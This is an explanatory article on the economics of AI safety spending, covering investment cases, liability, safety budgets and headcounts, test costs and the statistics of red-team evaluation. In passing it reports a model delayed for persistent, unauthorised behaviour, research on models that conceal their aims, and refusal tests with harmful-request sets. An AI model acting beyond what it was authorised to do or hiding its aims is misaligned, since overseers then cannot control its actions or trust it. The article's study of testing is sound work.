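# How AI companies weigh safety and validation spending against product development and competition

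## The spending decision and the terms it uses

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems divide their money, researchers and time between making those systems more capable and checking whether they are safe and work as advertised. A month of testing can delay a new product by a month, and the company usually has to commit to the testing before it knows whether there are any problems to find. Economists treat the choice as an investment under uncertainty, much like a drug maker's decision to run another trial.

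A hypothetical company has finished a model that it could release on Monday, and a rival is about to launch a similar one. The safety team asks for three more months of testing because nobody has yet tried the model on long jobs with access to customers' email and payment accounts. The company would have to pay for salaries and computing time, and the rival would have three months to sign up customers who might never come back. The company would be accepting these losses to look for a fault that may not exist.

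AI companies have publicly delayed models over safety concerns. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Companies can also face this choice before they have a model to test. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intent). No specific incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays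 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

### Safety research, validation and features

Safety research is work to understand, prevent or detect harmful behaviour or misuse of AI systems. One example is a study of why models sometimes conceal their aims, which may not improve the model about to be released. Validation, such as the three-month test, checks whether a particular system is safe and performs as claimed, before or after release. Feature development is work meant to add abilities or products that customers pay for, such as a voice mode.

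Many projects fall into two of these categories at once. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot answers a question about cancellation terms with unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies are willing to train a safer model on their own data or pay the model's developer for extra safety training. That training counts as safety research because it prevents harmful behaviour, and as a feature because the agencies pay for it. A project can also be both research and validation, as when a team invents a way to detect concealed aims and tries it first on the model awaiting release.

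Because of this overlap, a company that files the travel agencies' training under "safety" will appear to spend more on safety than one that files the same work under "product", which is one reason to read published budgets with care. An investment case for a project with two purposes should count both benefits and count the cost once.

### The investment case as one inequality

Whatever its label, a project is worth the money if

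**losses avoided + revenue gained + value of the knowledge > direct cost + cost of delay**

Each term is an amount of money, and each measures the difference between doing the project and not doing it.

*Losses avoided* are the lawsuits, fines, refunds and lost customers that the work prevents. A test prevents these losses only if a bad result would lead the company to fix the model, restrict it or keep it off the market. If the company would launch the model as planned whatever the testers find, this term is zero, however good the test is.

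*Revenue gained* comes from customers, such as the travel agencies, who would have paid less or not bought at all without evidence of safety.

*Value of the knowledge*, the third term, should cover only what is still useful after the release decision, such as a set of tests that the company can run again on its next model or a training method that it can patent. This differs from what economists call the "value of information", which is how much better a decision should turn out because somebody ran a test first. For a test before release, most of that improvement consists of avoided accidents, which the first term already counts, so including them here would count them twice.

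*Direct cost* includes salaries, computing power and outside testers' fees. It should also include opportunity cost, which is what scarce staff and chips would have earned in their best alternative use. Without it, the inequality compares running the test with doing nothing, although the company would usually use those resources to build a product feature instead.

*Cost of delay* is the profit and market position that the company loses by releasing later. It is often the larger of the two costs, but testing adds to it only if it postpones the release. Tests that run while engineers are still finishing the billing system, for example, do not postpone it.

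Some of the five terms are easier to estimate than others. A finance department can price three months of staff and computing fairly closely. An estimate of the losses avoided can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because it is the chance of a fault multiplied by the size of the loss, and both are uncertain.

### The economic terms

That multiplication gives an *expected value*, which is the size of each possible outcome times its probability, added up over all the outcomes. A 2 percent chance of losing $500 million has an expected value of minus $10 million. If testing and repair reduce the chance to 1 percent, they avoid an expected loss of $5 million, even though the company will lose either $500 million or nothing. The method suits a company that makes many similar bets, because its average result will probably be close to the expected value. If a single loss would bankrupt a company,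 it has reason to pay more for protection than the expected loss that the protection avoids.

*Discounting* converts future money into its value today. Money in hand can earn a return, so a company that can earn 10 percent a year should value $110 million next year the same as $100 million now. Discounting tends to count against safety work, which costs money this quarter and may prevent a lawsuit three years from now.

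A company's decision about safety spending depends on who pays for an accident as well as how much harm it does. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a theoretical study of when companies release AI systems, uses D for the total harm that an unsafe system does to society and L for the company's *liability*, the part the company has to pay for. The remainder, D − L, is *external harm*, which falls on other people. If a chatbot's bad medical advice does $10 million of harm and the company settles for $3 million, the external harm is $7 million. A company that considers only its own profit would count $3 million as losses avoided, while a government making the same calculation for the public would count $10 million.

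Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it first sells shares to the public, shows how wide the gap could be between the harm a company causes and the harm it pays for. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Anthropic warns in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. Whatever a court orders, a company can pay only what it owns and what its insurers cover, so any harm beyond that is external. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti complains that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors. That is roughly what one should expect of a document written for people buying shares, and it makes the prospectus a fair picture of which harms reach a company's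 accounts and which do not.

*First-mover advantage* is the extra market share that a company keeps because it released before its rivals. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms that launch together split the market evenly, but a firm that launches first with a safe product keeps more than half after its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why this might hold in AI. Early users generate data that improves the product, which attracts more users. Customers who have built an AI agent into their daily work and taught it their preferences find it hard to switch. A company with a better model can also use it to write code and build the next model faster. Choi and colleagues concede that these effects are stronger in some applications than in others, so a company should estimate its own advantage and not assume a large one.

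A *spillover* is a benefit that one company's research gives to others who did not pay for it. For example, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had published all its work on one line of research so that others could benefit. This may make rivals' models safer, which is good for the public, but the gain does not appear in Anthropic's accounts unless it returns indirectly, such as through a better reputation or easier hiring.

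### Why a feature is easier to defend

A team that ships a feature can show its managers how many people use it and what they pay, but a safety team that does its job well can often show only a year without accidents. Managers can't tell from that alone whether the team prevented an accident or none would have happened anyway.

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied this problem in more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil. They found that most organisations reward people who rescue troubled projects at the last minute more than people whose work keeps projects out of trouble. Delayed consequences make this worse. A factory supervisor who skips maintenance gets more output immediately, but the breakdowns come later, when few people will connect them with the skipped maintenance.

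Their numerical example shows how managers draw the wrong lesson. Managers want six more hours of productive work a week from each employee, so they apply pressure. Employees find two of the hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and the other four by cutting training and work on improving how the job is done. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth and conclude that pressure works, even though four of those hours came from activities that future performance depends on. None of the cases concerns AI, but a company that shortens its testing to meet a launch date would get the same misleading feedback, because the launch happens on time and a fault may take months to surface.

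The second difficulty is that much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. Its example is a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm, and they may not be the company's customers.

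Even when customers pay for an AI system, its developer may not receive the full benefit of making it safer. In Tsoy's model, the travel agencies lose reputation when the chatbot makes mistakes, while the AI developer earns only an access fee. Extra safety training makes the chatbot worth more to every agency, but the developer has to bargain for a share of that gain, and its share may not cover the cost of the training that would be best for the industry as a whole. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice. It excludes catastrophes, for which the gap between the total benefit and the developer's share could well be larger.

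Safety research is also at a disadvantage because its cost comes early and does not depend on how many people use the result. One company pays to discover a method, and the rest can copy it for much less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers, together with the upfront cost, probably leave exploratory safety research in short supply. The same argument is usually made for public research grants.

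A company that considers only its own interests may test too little or too much. When a safe and useful product reaches users three months late, they miss out on its benefits during that time, and most of that loss does not appear in the company's accounts. Choi and colleagues count these as consumer benefits that the company does not capture. The company therefore overlooks some of the public harm from waiting as well as some of the public benefit, and which omission is larger depends on the product.

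A company can also bind itself to consider more than its own profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this status requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Some external harm therefore belongs under losses avoided in the inequality, though the status does not fix how much. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit conflicts with profit, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). A three-month delay when a rival is about to launch is one such conflict.

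### The invented company's starting position

The invented company has two periods in which to sell its model, each as long as the test its safety team has proposed. A safe release earns $100 million of profit in each period while the company has the market to itself. If the company releases now and the model is safe, it earns $200 million over the two periods, but if it tests first, it can sell only in the second.

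The rest of the set-up follows Choi and colleagues. The model has a hidden fault with probability λ (lambda). If the company releases a faulty model, an accident happens in the same period, and the company pays its liability L and withdraws the model, which prevents further harm. A test reveals an existing fault with probability β (beta), the detection rate, and never raises a false alarm. The weight δ (delta) is how much a dollar of second-period profit counts relative to a dollar now. Discounting pulls δ below one, but a longer second period or a growing market can push it above one. If δ is one, a safe model released today is worth $200 million.

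Some of these assumptions are too optimistic. Real tests sometimes flag harmless behaviour, and engineers then spend weeks investigating faults that do not exist. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that users have downloaded. The assumption that a fault always causes an accident in the first period of sale is too pessimistic, since a real fault can go unnoticed for years.

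## What AI companies spend on safety research and testing

AI companies do not report safety spending under any common accounting heading, so shareholders cannot look it up as they can a drug maker's research spending. Outsiders have had to estimate it from evidence such as the number of safety staff, the topics of published research, or public promises of computing power ("compute").

### Total spending, for scale

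Safety spending has to be compared with a total, and the choice of total can change the resulting share tenfold. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on compute for research and development (R&D). The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The figure for the third company, OpenAI, is an estimate by Epoch AI, the research group that published the comparison.

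Denain and Wu then worked out how much of that compute went into final training runs, the runs that produce the models a company releases. For most models they started from the number of arithmetic operations in the run and converted it into money:

**cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed per hour × share of that speed achieved) × price per chip-hour**

A training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations takes about 3.4 million chip-hours on chips that can do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second and average a quarter of that speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $6.7 million. Denain and Wu allow for speeds of 15 to 35 percent of the maximum in the main stage of training and prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, so the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million.

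Final training runs took about 10 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The companies spent the rest on trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. That remainder presumably includes safety experiments, but Denain and Wu had no data to separate them. Comparing safety spending with "the cost of training a model" can therefore be misleading. For example, if OpenAI had spent $50 million on safety compute in 2024 (a hypothetical figure), that would have been 10 percent of the cost of its final runs but 1 percent of its R&D compute spending.

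Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion, against revenue of $13.07 billion. The figures come from leaked accounts that the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus was the best chance so far to find a safety budget in official accounts. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports operating expenses of about $17 billion for the first half of 2026. These included $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, which leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else.

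The compute and personnel categories each combine spending for all purposes. A safety researcher's salary would fall under personnel along with a product engineer's, and an experiment on deceptive behaviour would fall under compute along with customers' coding sessions. Franzen gives no separate amount for safety, or even for research as a whole. A note in Anthropic's prospectus, which is more than 300 pages long, could still contain one, but neither Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, nor Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, mentions one.

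| Company and period | What the figure covers | Amount | One percent of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | R&D compute, estimated | $5 billion | $50 million | Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2025 | All costs, from leaked accounts | $34 billion | $340 million | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | $90 million | Franzen |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Personnel | $3.15 billion | $32 million | Franzen |
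| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | R&D compute | $141 million | $1.4 million | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | R&D compute bought from outside suppliers | $216 million | $2.2 million | Denain and Wu |

The accounts also show why a safety experiment can cost more in one quarter than in the next. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic usually contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it pays for most of its chips whether or not it uses them. An experiment on idle chips therefore costs almost nothing extra. But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. This spending was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. When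 chips are that scarce, using some for safety research has a high opportunity cost, which the accounts do not record.

### Counting safety staff

In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate of the companies' safety staffing rather than their spending. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would mean a few hundred people, since a large airliner holds roughly 250 to 400 passengers.

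Employing a few hundred people costs little by this industry's standards. If 300 people each cost $1 million a year in pay and shares (an assumption, not a reported figure), the total would be $300 million a year. Anthropic alone was spending on personnel at a rate of $6.3 billion a year in the first half of 2026, about 21 times as much.

Olson also writes that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. That may well be true, but much of that money buys chips, and spending on almost any group of employees looks small by comparison. Anthropic's entire personnel cost was about a third of its compute cost. It would be more informative to compare safety researchers with the researchers who work on new abilities.

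A headcount also depends on job titles. It may include every manager on the safety team but leave out a product engineer who spends two days a week stopping a model from leaking customers' data. Research output also depends on computing power. Fifty researchers with plenty of chips can run experiments that 200 without them cannot, so a company could double its safety staff and still get less research done if it gave them fewer chips.

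### Counting publications

Outsiders can measure how much of a company's published research concerns safety more easily than how much it spends on safety, because the publications are public. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, published in January 2026, covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A program collected the titles and dates. Google's Gemini model then used each title to estimate the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a trend line for each company.

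The safety share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, a trend the author calls "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

That conclusion asks a lot of a set of blog titles. Anthropic puts many of its safety papers on a separate alignment site, which the count left out. The author also offers an innocent explanation, which is that Anthropic's product teams may simply have started to publish more. A little algebra shows how much difference this could make. Let *s* be the true share of a company's research that is about safety, *p* the fraction of its safety work that it publishes, and *q* the fraction of its other work that it publishes. Then

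**safety share of publications = s × p ÷ [s × p + (1 − s) × q]**

Suppose a company has 100 projects, of which 20 are about safety. It publishes 15 of those but only 5 of the other 80, because publishing the rest would help its rivals. Safety then makes up 75 percent of its publications but 20 percent of its projects. If it publishes 15 of the other projects the next year instead of 5, the safety share of its publications drops to 50 percent, although it has not moved any staff or money.

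AI companies don't publish most of their work on improving language models, so a publication count tends to overstate safety's share of their research. DeepMind is a partial exception because it publishes a good deal of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots. Those papers lower its safety share but don't show how it divides its effort on its most capable models. The count's author acknowledges that a blog post and an indexed paper are different units, and trusts the DeepMind share more than the other two as a guide to how researchers spend their time. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the count is better evidence of what the companies chose to put on their front pages than of what they spent.

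### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known commitment of a specific share of resources to safety research in July 2023. It announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and said this work would receive 20 percent of the compute the company had secured to date, over four years. Co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike.

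Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Kahn relied on unnamed people who knew the team's work, but their account fits Leike's public statement.

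Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, its wording allowed very different amounts of computing power. A company might have 100,000 chips on the day of the announcement and a million four years later. Twenty percent of the original chips would be 20,000, or 2 percent of the final total. If "over four years" means that the team gets one year's use of those 20,000 chips, spread evenly across the period, it would have 5,000 at a time, or half a percent of the final total.

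"Secured" can be read just as loosely, since it can include capacity that nobody has built yet. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute commitments came to $895.4 billion in its amended filing of November 2026. If Anthropic made the same promise today, 20 percent would be about $179 billion over many years if measured against those commitments, but $1.8 billion if measured against the compute it paid for in the first half of 2026.

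Companies' stated dollar budgets are far smaller, and the clearest ones cover money given to outsiders. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a joint AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million. Two months later, OpenAI set aside $10 million for grants to outside researchers working on superalignment. Such grants are easy to verify because somebody else receives the money, but they are weak evidence of what the same companies spend on their own staff.

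### What it costs to run a test

Individual tests are easier to price than whole programmes. Companies charge for model use by the token, a small piece of text, so the computing cost of an evaluation is roughly

**tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token**

An evaluation with 500 tasks, 10 attempts at each, 2 million tokens per attempt and a price of $10 per million tokens costs $100,000. A developer that tests its own model pays less than the list price. Forlini reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute, so on average $100,000 of sales used less than $50,000 of compute. But if the chips would otherwise have served paying customers, the evaluation costs the developer the full list price in lost sales.

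Most published testing costs are lower than that example. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton University, spent about $40,000 in 2025 on 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. Kyle Wiggers reported in TechCrunch in April 2025 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had paid $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 through seven benchmarks, compared with $109 for the older GPT-4o. Testing o1 cost more largely because it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. These are 2025 prices, and the tests mainly measure ability. Testing a current model could cost much more, because agents that work on a task for hours produce many more tokens.

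Staff usually cost more than computing. At the $1 million per person per year assumed earlier, ten specialists who spend three months designing attacks on a model and reading the results cost $2.5 million, which is 25 times the computing bill in the example.

Prices for outside audits of the most capable models are mostly private. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated costs for "high-risk" products such as software that screens job applicants. It expected outside verification to cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a system worth about €170,000, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the rules. An audit of a general-purpose model covers far more possible uses, so these figures are not a sound basis for estimating what a company like OpenAI would pay.

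Liability may also cost a company more than the fee for an outside audit. According to Franzen, some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. A company considering such an audit should count the expected cost of those claims as well as the fee.

A large developer can easily afford bills of this size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, and *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) puts the proceeds of its November share sale at a further $81.3 billion. A few million dollars is unlikely to decide whether such a company runs a test. Specialists' time, chips and time lost to a delayed release are harder to replace. For a start-up with $5 million in the bank, the same test would use up much of its money.

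### Why these figures give no range

None of these measures shows how to count work that serves both safety and the product, like the travel agencies' chatbot training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a much larger example. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version in 2017, partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, and OpenAI later used the technique to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. If all such training counts as safety, then so does a large part of the spending on building a chatbot, but leaving it out omits one of the most widely used results of safety research.

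A company's reported safety share can depend heavily on whether it counts safety work that also improves the product. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on R&D, including $30 million on work that only a safety team would want and $120 million on safety work that also improves the product. It could honestly report a safety share of 3 percent by counting only the first category, or 15 percent by counting both.

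The company usually decides which figure to give, and its choice may depend on the audience. It has reason to use the wide definition when recruiting safety researchers or talking to regulators, but can have reason to use a narrower one with investors. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

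The public evidence therefore does not support even a wide range for the share of spending that goes to safety at any of these companies, and it gives no sound basis for ranking them. Olson's headcount suggests that dedicated safety staff are few compared with the industry's total workforce, but it leaves out compute and everyone who does safety work under another title. A claim that a developer spends 2 percent or 20 percent on safety should not go into an investment case unless it comes with a definition of safety spending and a figure for total spending.

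Strauss and O'Reilly point out that American oil and gas producers must report output, prices and production costs under common definitions, and they want AI companies to do the same for tokens. They do not ask companies to report safety spending separately. To require that, regulators would first need a rule for counting work that serves both safety and product development. They would also need companies to report compute and staff time separately, since a company can devote a lot of one to safety and little of the other.

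## How to calculate what a test before release is worth

A company can decide whether to test its own model without knowing what anyone else spends on safety. It needs to estimate how likely the model is to have a serious fault, how much an accident would cost, and how often the test would catch the fault. Choi and colleagues first put these estimates into a simple model of a company with no competitors, then add a rival that makes waiting more expensive.

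Suppose the invented company's model has a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault (λ = 0.1), and the proposed three-month test would catch it 80 percent of the time (β = 0.8). An accident would cost the company $1.2 billion, or 12 times the profit from one period of safe sales (L = 12). That liability is an assumption chosen to make the decision close. Money in the second period is worth the same as money now (δ = 1), and the formulas use units of $100 million.

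### Releasing now or testing first

Releasing now earns the company 1 + δ if the model is safe and costs it L if the model is faulty. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

**release now = (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL**

With the company's numbers, this is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 12 = 0.60, or $60 million.

If the company tests first, a safe model earns only the second period's profit. A faulty model that the test catches never goes on sale, so it brings in no profit and causes no accident. But the test misses a fault with probability 1 − β, and the company then pays L. The expected profit is

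**test first = δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]**

This comes to 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 12 = 0.66, or $66 million.

Neither figure includes the cost of running the test, so the company should pay up to $6 million for it. A test that needs ten specialists for three months ($2.5 million) and $100,000 of computing would leave the company $3.4 million better off than releasing now.

The $6 million is a small difference between two large amounts. In the investment inequality, the cost of delay is one period of sales, worth $90 million on average because the model has a 90 percent chance of being safe. The losses avoided are worth $96 million, because the test removes an 8 percent chance of a $1.2 billion accident. An error of 10 percent in either amount could reverse the decision.

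### Where the test's value comes from

Suppose the company had to wait until the second period anyway. If it then released the model untested, its expected profit would be (1 − λ) − λL, a loss of $30 million. With the test, it would expect to make $66 million. The $96 million difference equals λβL, the chance of a fault (λ) times the chance that the test catches it (β) times the liability the company then avoids (L). Choi and colleagues call this difference the informational value of testing.

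All of that value comes from the 8 percent of cases in which the test stops a release. A clean result saves no money, because the company would have released the model without the test. It only lowers the company's estimate of the chance of a fault, from 10 percent to λ(1 − β) ÷ (1 − λβ), or about 2.2 percent.

The company should not pay $96 million for the test, however, because it has better alternatives than releasing an untested model in the second period. It could keep the model off the market and earn nothing, which would make the test worth $66 million. It could also release now and expect to earn $60 million, which makes the test worth only $6 million.

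Releasing now is the better of those alternatives because it shows whether the model is safe. Release loses $30 million on average in the first period, but if no accident happens, the company knows that the model is safe and can sell it for another period. If an accident happens, the company withdraws the model and avoids a second accident. Choi and colleagues value this information at λL, or $120 million here. That is more than the test's $96 million because release reveals every fault, though it does so by causing an accident, while the test reveals 80 percent of them.

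That experiment also affects other people, through external harm and consumer benefits that the company ignores. Let C be the benefit to consumers for each dollar of profit. Choi and colleagues show that the company's timing is best for society when D ÷ L, the total harm divided by the liability, equals 1 + C. If the ratio is larger, the company releases some models that society would prefer it to test first.

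For example, suppose consumers gain a dollar for every dollar of profit (C = 1) and an accident does $3 billion of harm in total (D = 30). Releasing now is then worth $60 million to society, and testing first is worth $120 million. Society should be willing to pay up to $60 million for a test that is worth $6 million to the company. If the test cost $20 million, the company would skip it.

### How accurate the test has to be

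The hypothetical company should release now if the test's detection rate is below 75 percent. At 70 percent, testing first would be worth $54 million even if the test were free, which is less than the value of releasing now.

Choi and colleagues also find a detection rate below which testing cannot change the decision, however likely the fault and however large the liability:

**β\* = δ ÷ (1 + δ)**

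When δ is one, this threshold is 50 percent. A test with that detection rate halves the expected liability, but waiting for it also halves the time in which the company can sell. Testing first is therefore worth half as much as releasing now. The company does better to release now if that is profitable, and if it isn't, testing first loses money too.

A test that catches between 50 and 75 percent of faults can still be worthwhile for a riskier model. If the model had a 15 percent chance of a fault, releasing it now would lose $10 million on average, but first running a test that catches 60 percent of faults would earn $13 million on average.

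The weight δ needs care when the second period is longer than the first. If the company can sell for nine months after a three-month test, it might set δ at three. Releasing now is then worth $240 million and testing first $198 million. But this weight triples both the profit and the liability from a later accident, and a single accident doesn't necessarily cost more because the sales period is longer. If an accident costs $1.2 billion whenever it happens, testing first is still worth $6 million more than releasing now.

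### When a release cannot be undone

These calculations assume that the company can withdraw a faulty model. It cannot do so after publishing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that others need to run their own copies. A faulty model then causes an accident in each period, and releasing now is worth 2 × (0.9 − 1.2) = −0.60, a loss of $60 million, if the company stays liable for copies it no longer controls. If it does not, the accidents continue and other people bear the losses.

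Testing first is still worth $66 million, because the model is on sale for only one period. Without the test, the company's best choice is now to keep the model off the market and earn nothing, so the test is worth up to $66 million instead of $6 million. Even a poor test makes testing first profitable if its detection rate is above 25 percent and it costs little.

| Chance of a fault | Release now, can withdraw | Release now, cannot withdraw | Test first |
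|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $172 million | $148 million | $93 million |
| 5% | $130 million | $70 million | $83 million |
| 10% | $60 million | −$60 million | $66 million |
| 20% | −$80 million | −$320 million | $32 million |
| 30% | −$220 million | −$580 million | −$2 million |

If the chance of a fault is 5 percent, the company should release a model without testing it if it can withdraw the model later, but should test it first if it can't. At 30 percent, it should release neither kind of model, because even one that passes the test is too likely to be faulty.

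*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies the same choice for a whole economy. Each industry can adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries will be unable to go back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent.

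The best policy in that example is to adopt the technology slowly, taking about 40 years to reach every industry. If the technology makes the economy grow faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit far in the future, so a short delay gives up less of it.

These long delays depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's simplifying assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use, and that wider use makes them easier to notice. In that case, society should adopt faster to learn about the harms, if it can reverse adoption. Faster adoption can be right even when the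 expected harm in the first period exceeds the benefit, for the same reason that the invented company might accept an expected first-period loss of $30 million.

If adoption is irreversible, how quickly to adopt a technology in Gans's model depends on what society already believes about it. A government that expects more good than harm should slow adoption, because it may be unable to undo a mistake. One that expects more harm than good would otherwise not adopt the technology, but may want some early use to learn whether that expectation is right.

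A company can apply this distinction to each fault that worries it. Testers can find out before release whether a model will explain how to make a poison, but they will have more trouble finding out how it affects education. Gans points out that generative AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but may also give them new, personalised ways to learn, and these effects depend on how millions of people respond. For a fault that appears only in use, the detection rate is close to zero, so a company that tested for three more months would bear the cost of delay and get almost none of the benefit.

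### How much a clean result proves

Even for faults that testers can find, a clean result supports only a limited claim. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, and call it the 95 percent upper bound. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

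**upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the model fails less than 1 percent of the time, and 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1 percent. The same arithmetic applies when developers of driverless cars count test miles.

Drug companies use this rule when a side effect never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. That happens when people read the bound as an estimate. Three hundred tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1 percent, but also with a rate of zero.

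*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174 requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would have a 59 percent chance of refusing all 520.

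For that fault, then, the detection rate of AdvBench is 41 percent. If a single failure is enough to reveal a fault, the general formula is

**β = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The invented company can use this to calculate the cost of the 75 percent detection rate it needs. Finding a fault that appears once in 1,000 requests takes about 1,400 trials. At $2 a trial, slightly more than the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paid in 2025, those trials would cost $2,800. A fault that appears once in 100,000 requests would cost about $280,000 to find. One that appears once in 10 million would cost about $28 million, far more than the test is worth to the company, yet a system that answers a billion requests a day would produce that fault 100 times a day.

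*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each request produces a harmful answer, instead of recording one answer as safe or unsafe. This gets more information from each request, because a model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. The highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the sample grows, so the researchers could use 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. In tests of misuse, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a company about a fault that its tests never triggered, but too rough to settle a decision that depends on $6 million.

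The 3 ÷ n rule also requires independent trials, but test writers often produce many versions of the same request. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each group reduces the effective number of independent prompts to about 29 percent of the total. The 520 requests would then count as roughly 150, and the upper bound would rise to about 2 percent. Repeated answers to the same prompt are also correlated, because a prompt that gets one bad answer is likely to get another. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts for its Claude 2 model, so the 1,640 answers count as fewer than 1,640 independent trials.

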